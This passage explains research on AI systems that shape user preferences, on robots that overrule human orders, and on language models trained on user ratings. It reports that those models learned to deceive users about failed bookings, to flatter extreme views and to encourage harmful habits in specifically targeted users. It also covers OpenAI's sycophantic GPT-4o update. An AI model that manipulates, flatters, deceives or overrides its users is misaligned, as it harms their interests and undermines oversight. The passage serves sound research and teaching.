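A system can also change what the person wants. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. A DR-MDP has a reward function R_θ for each condition θ that the person might be in, which can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The rule for what happens next covers both the state and the person:

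$$T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$$

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob gives 10 points to doing nothing and −100 to conspiracy content. Once he has seen some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 to the content and −100 to doing nothing. These are the totals over three steps:

| Whose judgement counts | Never show the content | Always show it |
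|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob at the end | 30 | 300 |

Judging each step by Bob's preferences at the time is roughly what a recommender system does when it maximises clicks, and here it favours converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that, even if the scores are right, concluding that Bob is better off assumes that scores can be added over time and compared between two different versions of him. Scores from reward models fitted to comparisons don't support that assumption, because their overall level is arbitrary.

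Letting Bob's final preferences decide has some merit, because people often judge better in hindsight. A student may later be glad of a course that seemed pointless at the time. But the rule rewards manipulation equally if Bob ends up satisfied, and it favours converting him even when there is only one step.

Following Bob's initial preferences protects him from conversion, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system would aim to keep him one even if he later changes his mind. Retraining the reward model may not help, because if the system has preserved Bob's views, he would give the same feedback again. Following initial preferences can also lead to unwanted influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but will hate it once he becomes one. The system pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, where he receives a reward of −10 per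 step under his new preferences. The rule makes the most sense for someone like Alice, who asked her assistant in advance to refuse her later requests for fast food.

Carroll and colleagues consider five other rules.

| Rule | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Use the preferences the person would have had without the AI | It can still push Derek into poetry, and it gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences | Many tasks, such as summarising email, don't call for changing anyone |
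| Use current preferences, but forbid any change to their natural course | Often only doing nothing, or something close to it, is allowed | It rules out influence by construction |
| Look only one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the system is less capable | It prevents influence that takes several steps |
| Pick one version of the person as the authority | Someone has to choose the version | The person could choose in advance |
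| Act only if every version of the person is at least as well off as with no AI | Often only doing nothing qualifies | If so, perhaps nobody should build the system |

They also prove that judging each step by the person's preferences at that step can favour changing those preferences. Suppose there are only two reward functions, the outcome of every action is certain, and one action switches the person permanently from the first to the second. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the switch than without it, the rule favours switching once the planning horizon is long enough. Shorter horizons create a different problem, because a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait for the immediate click and ignore the later loss of trust.

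The mathematics doesn't determine which rule is right. Carroll and colleagues replace Bob with Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise when she is tired, but wants the nudges once she is energised. The numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and not Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model may leave out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that developers could collect every relevant fact, or find one "true" reward function behind all the versions of a person.

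*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise concludes that whether a change should count depends on why it happened. We can't tell the reason from the ratings. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if we measure alignment only by whether a system satisfies expressed preferences, we can't distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that shapes them.

### When to follow an order that the reward model contradicts

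If feedback can be mistaken, a system might do better by sometimes overruling it. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order in each round, uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, and then decides whether to obey. They define the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying:

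$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{order})\right]$$

If the robot's model of the person is right and the robot acts on its average estimate of the weights, Δ is never negative. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person always gives the best order. As the robot learns more, it eventually follows only optimal orders.

Suppose a user gives the best order 80% of the time and each mistake loses 1 point. A robot with the true weights gains an average of 0.2 points a round by overruling the mistakes. But suppose it can't measure how close it is to a laptop, and in 10% of rounds it overrules an order meant to protect the laptop, losing 5 points each time. These errors lose an average of 0.5 points a round, so overall the robot does 0.3 points a round worse than if it had obeyed every order.

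Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features. When the robot was missing features, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. With added irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it needed to but eventually reached the maximum advantage. The researchers therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

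How the robot estimates the weights also matters. A robot that uses the weights that make the orders most probable follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order best, as long as the weights can be large enough. Its choices also don't depend on how noisy it assumes the person to be. Neither property is guaranteed for the robot that is optimal when its model is correct.

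This gives the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders whatever they are, fits weights to each order separately, and checks whether those weights would lead it to choose the same action. If they often wouldn't, it is probably missing a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and just as well when none were. Bobu and colleagues' confidence score for pushes uses a similar idea.

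These results assume that the person's objective never changes and that the robot can't influence the orders it receives. If the manager changes her mind, an assistant that is confident in its old estimate will treat her new instruction as a mistake. Even an assistant that always obeys could influence her instructions by choosing to ask her while she is on her phone.

### Training on users' ratings

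In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to these users, and the researchers then trained it directly on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

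The experiments used four kinds of conversation. When users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, the model learned to give it. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views. When they were undecided about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, users asked for a booking but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

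The researchers then changed the harmful-habit conversations so that only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

Standard safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model then tried to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often barely changed after training on user ratings. With added safety data, they sometimes improved even though the model still encouraged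 harmful habits.

Only some of this is influence in Carroll and colleagues' sense. The users with harmful habits wanted encouragement before the model wrote anything, so their ratings were already a flawed guide to their interests. The booking lies worked because users couldn't see the error. The model changed users' behavior, and through it their later ratings, mainly in the conversations with undecided users. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that training will find and exploit such feedback where it exists, but it doesn't show how many real users give it.

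OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after a related problem with real users. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025 and made the model flatter people, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

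OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Since the user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, it was unlikely to reveal a flaw in them.

The withdrawal shows that a developer can put such a signal into a widely used product and fail to notice the result. It doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report the effect of each one. It also isn't evidence that the model changed what users wanted, since many people already give higher ratings to agreeable answers.

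Real ratings also give some support to the worry behind Williams and colleagues' simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by replacing the user's own judgement. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when this potential was moderate or severe. A policy trained on those ratings could learn to produce more such conversations. But each rating covered a whole conversation, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer. Asking users again a few weeks later, once they had seen how the advice turned out, would be a better test, although by then the assistant might have changed what they wanted.
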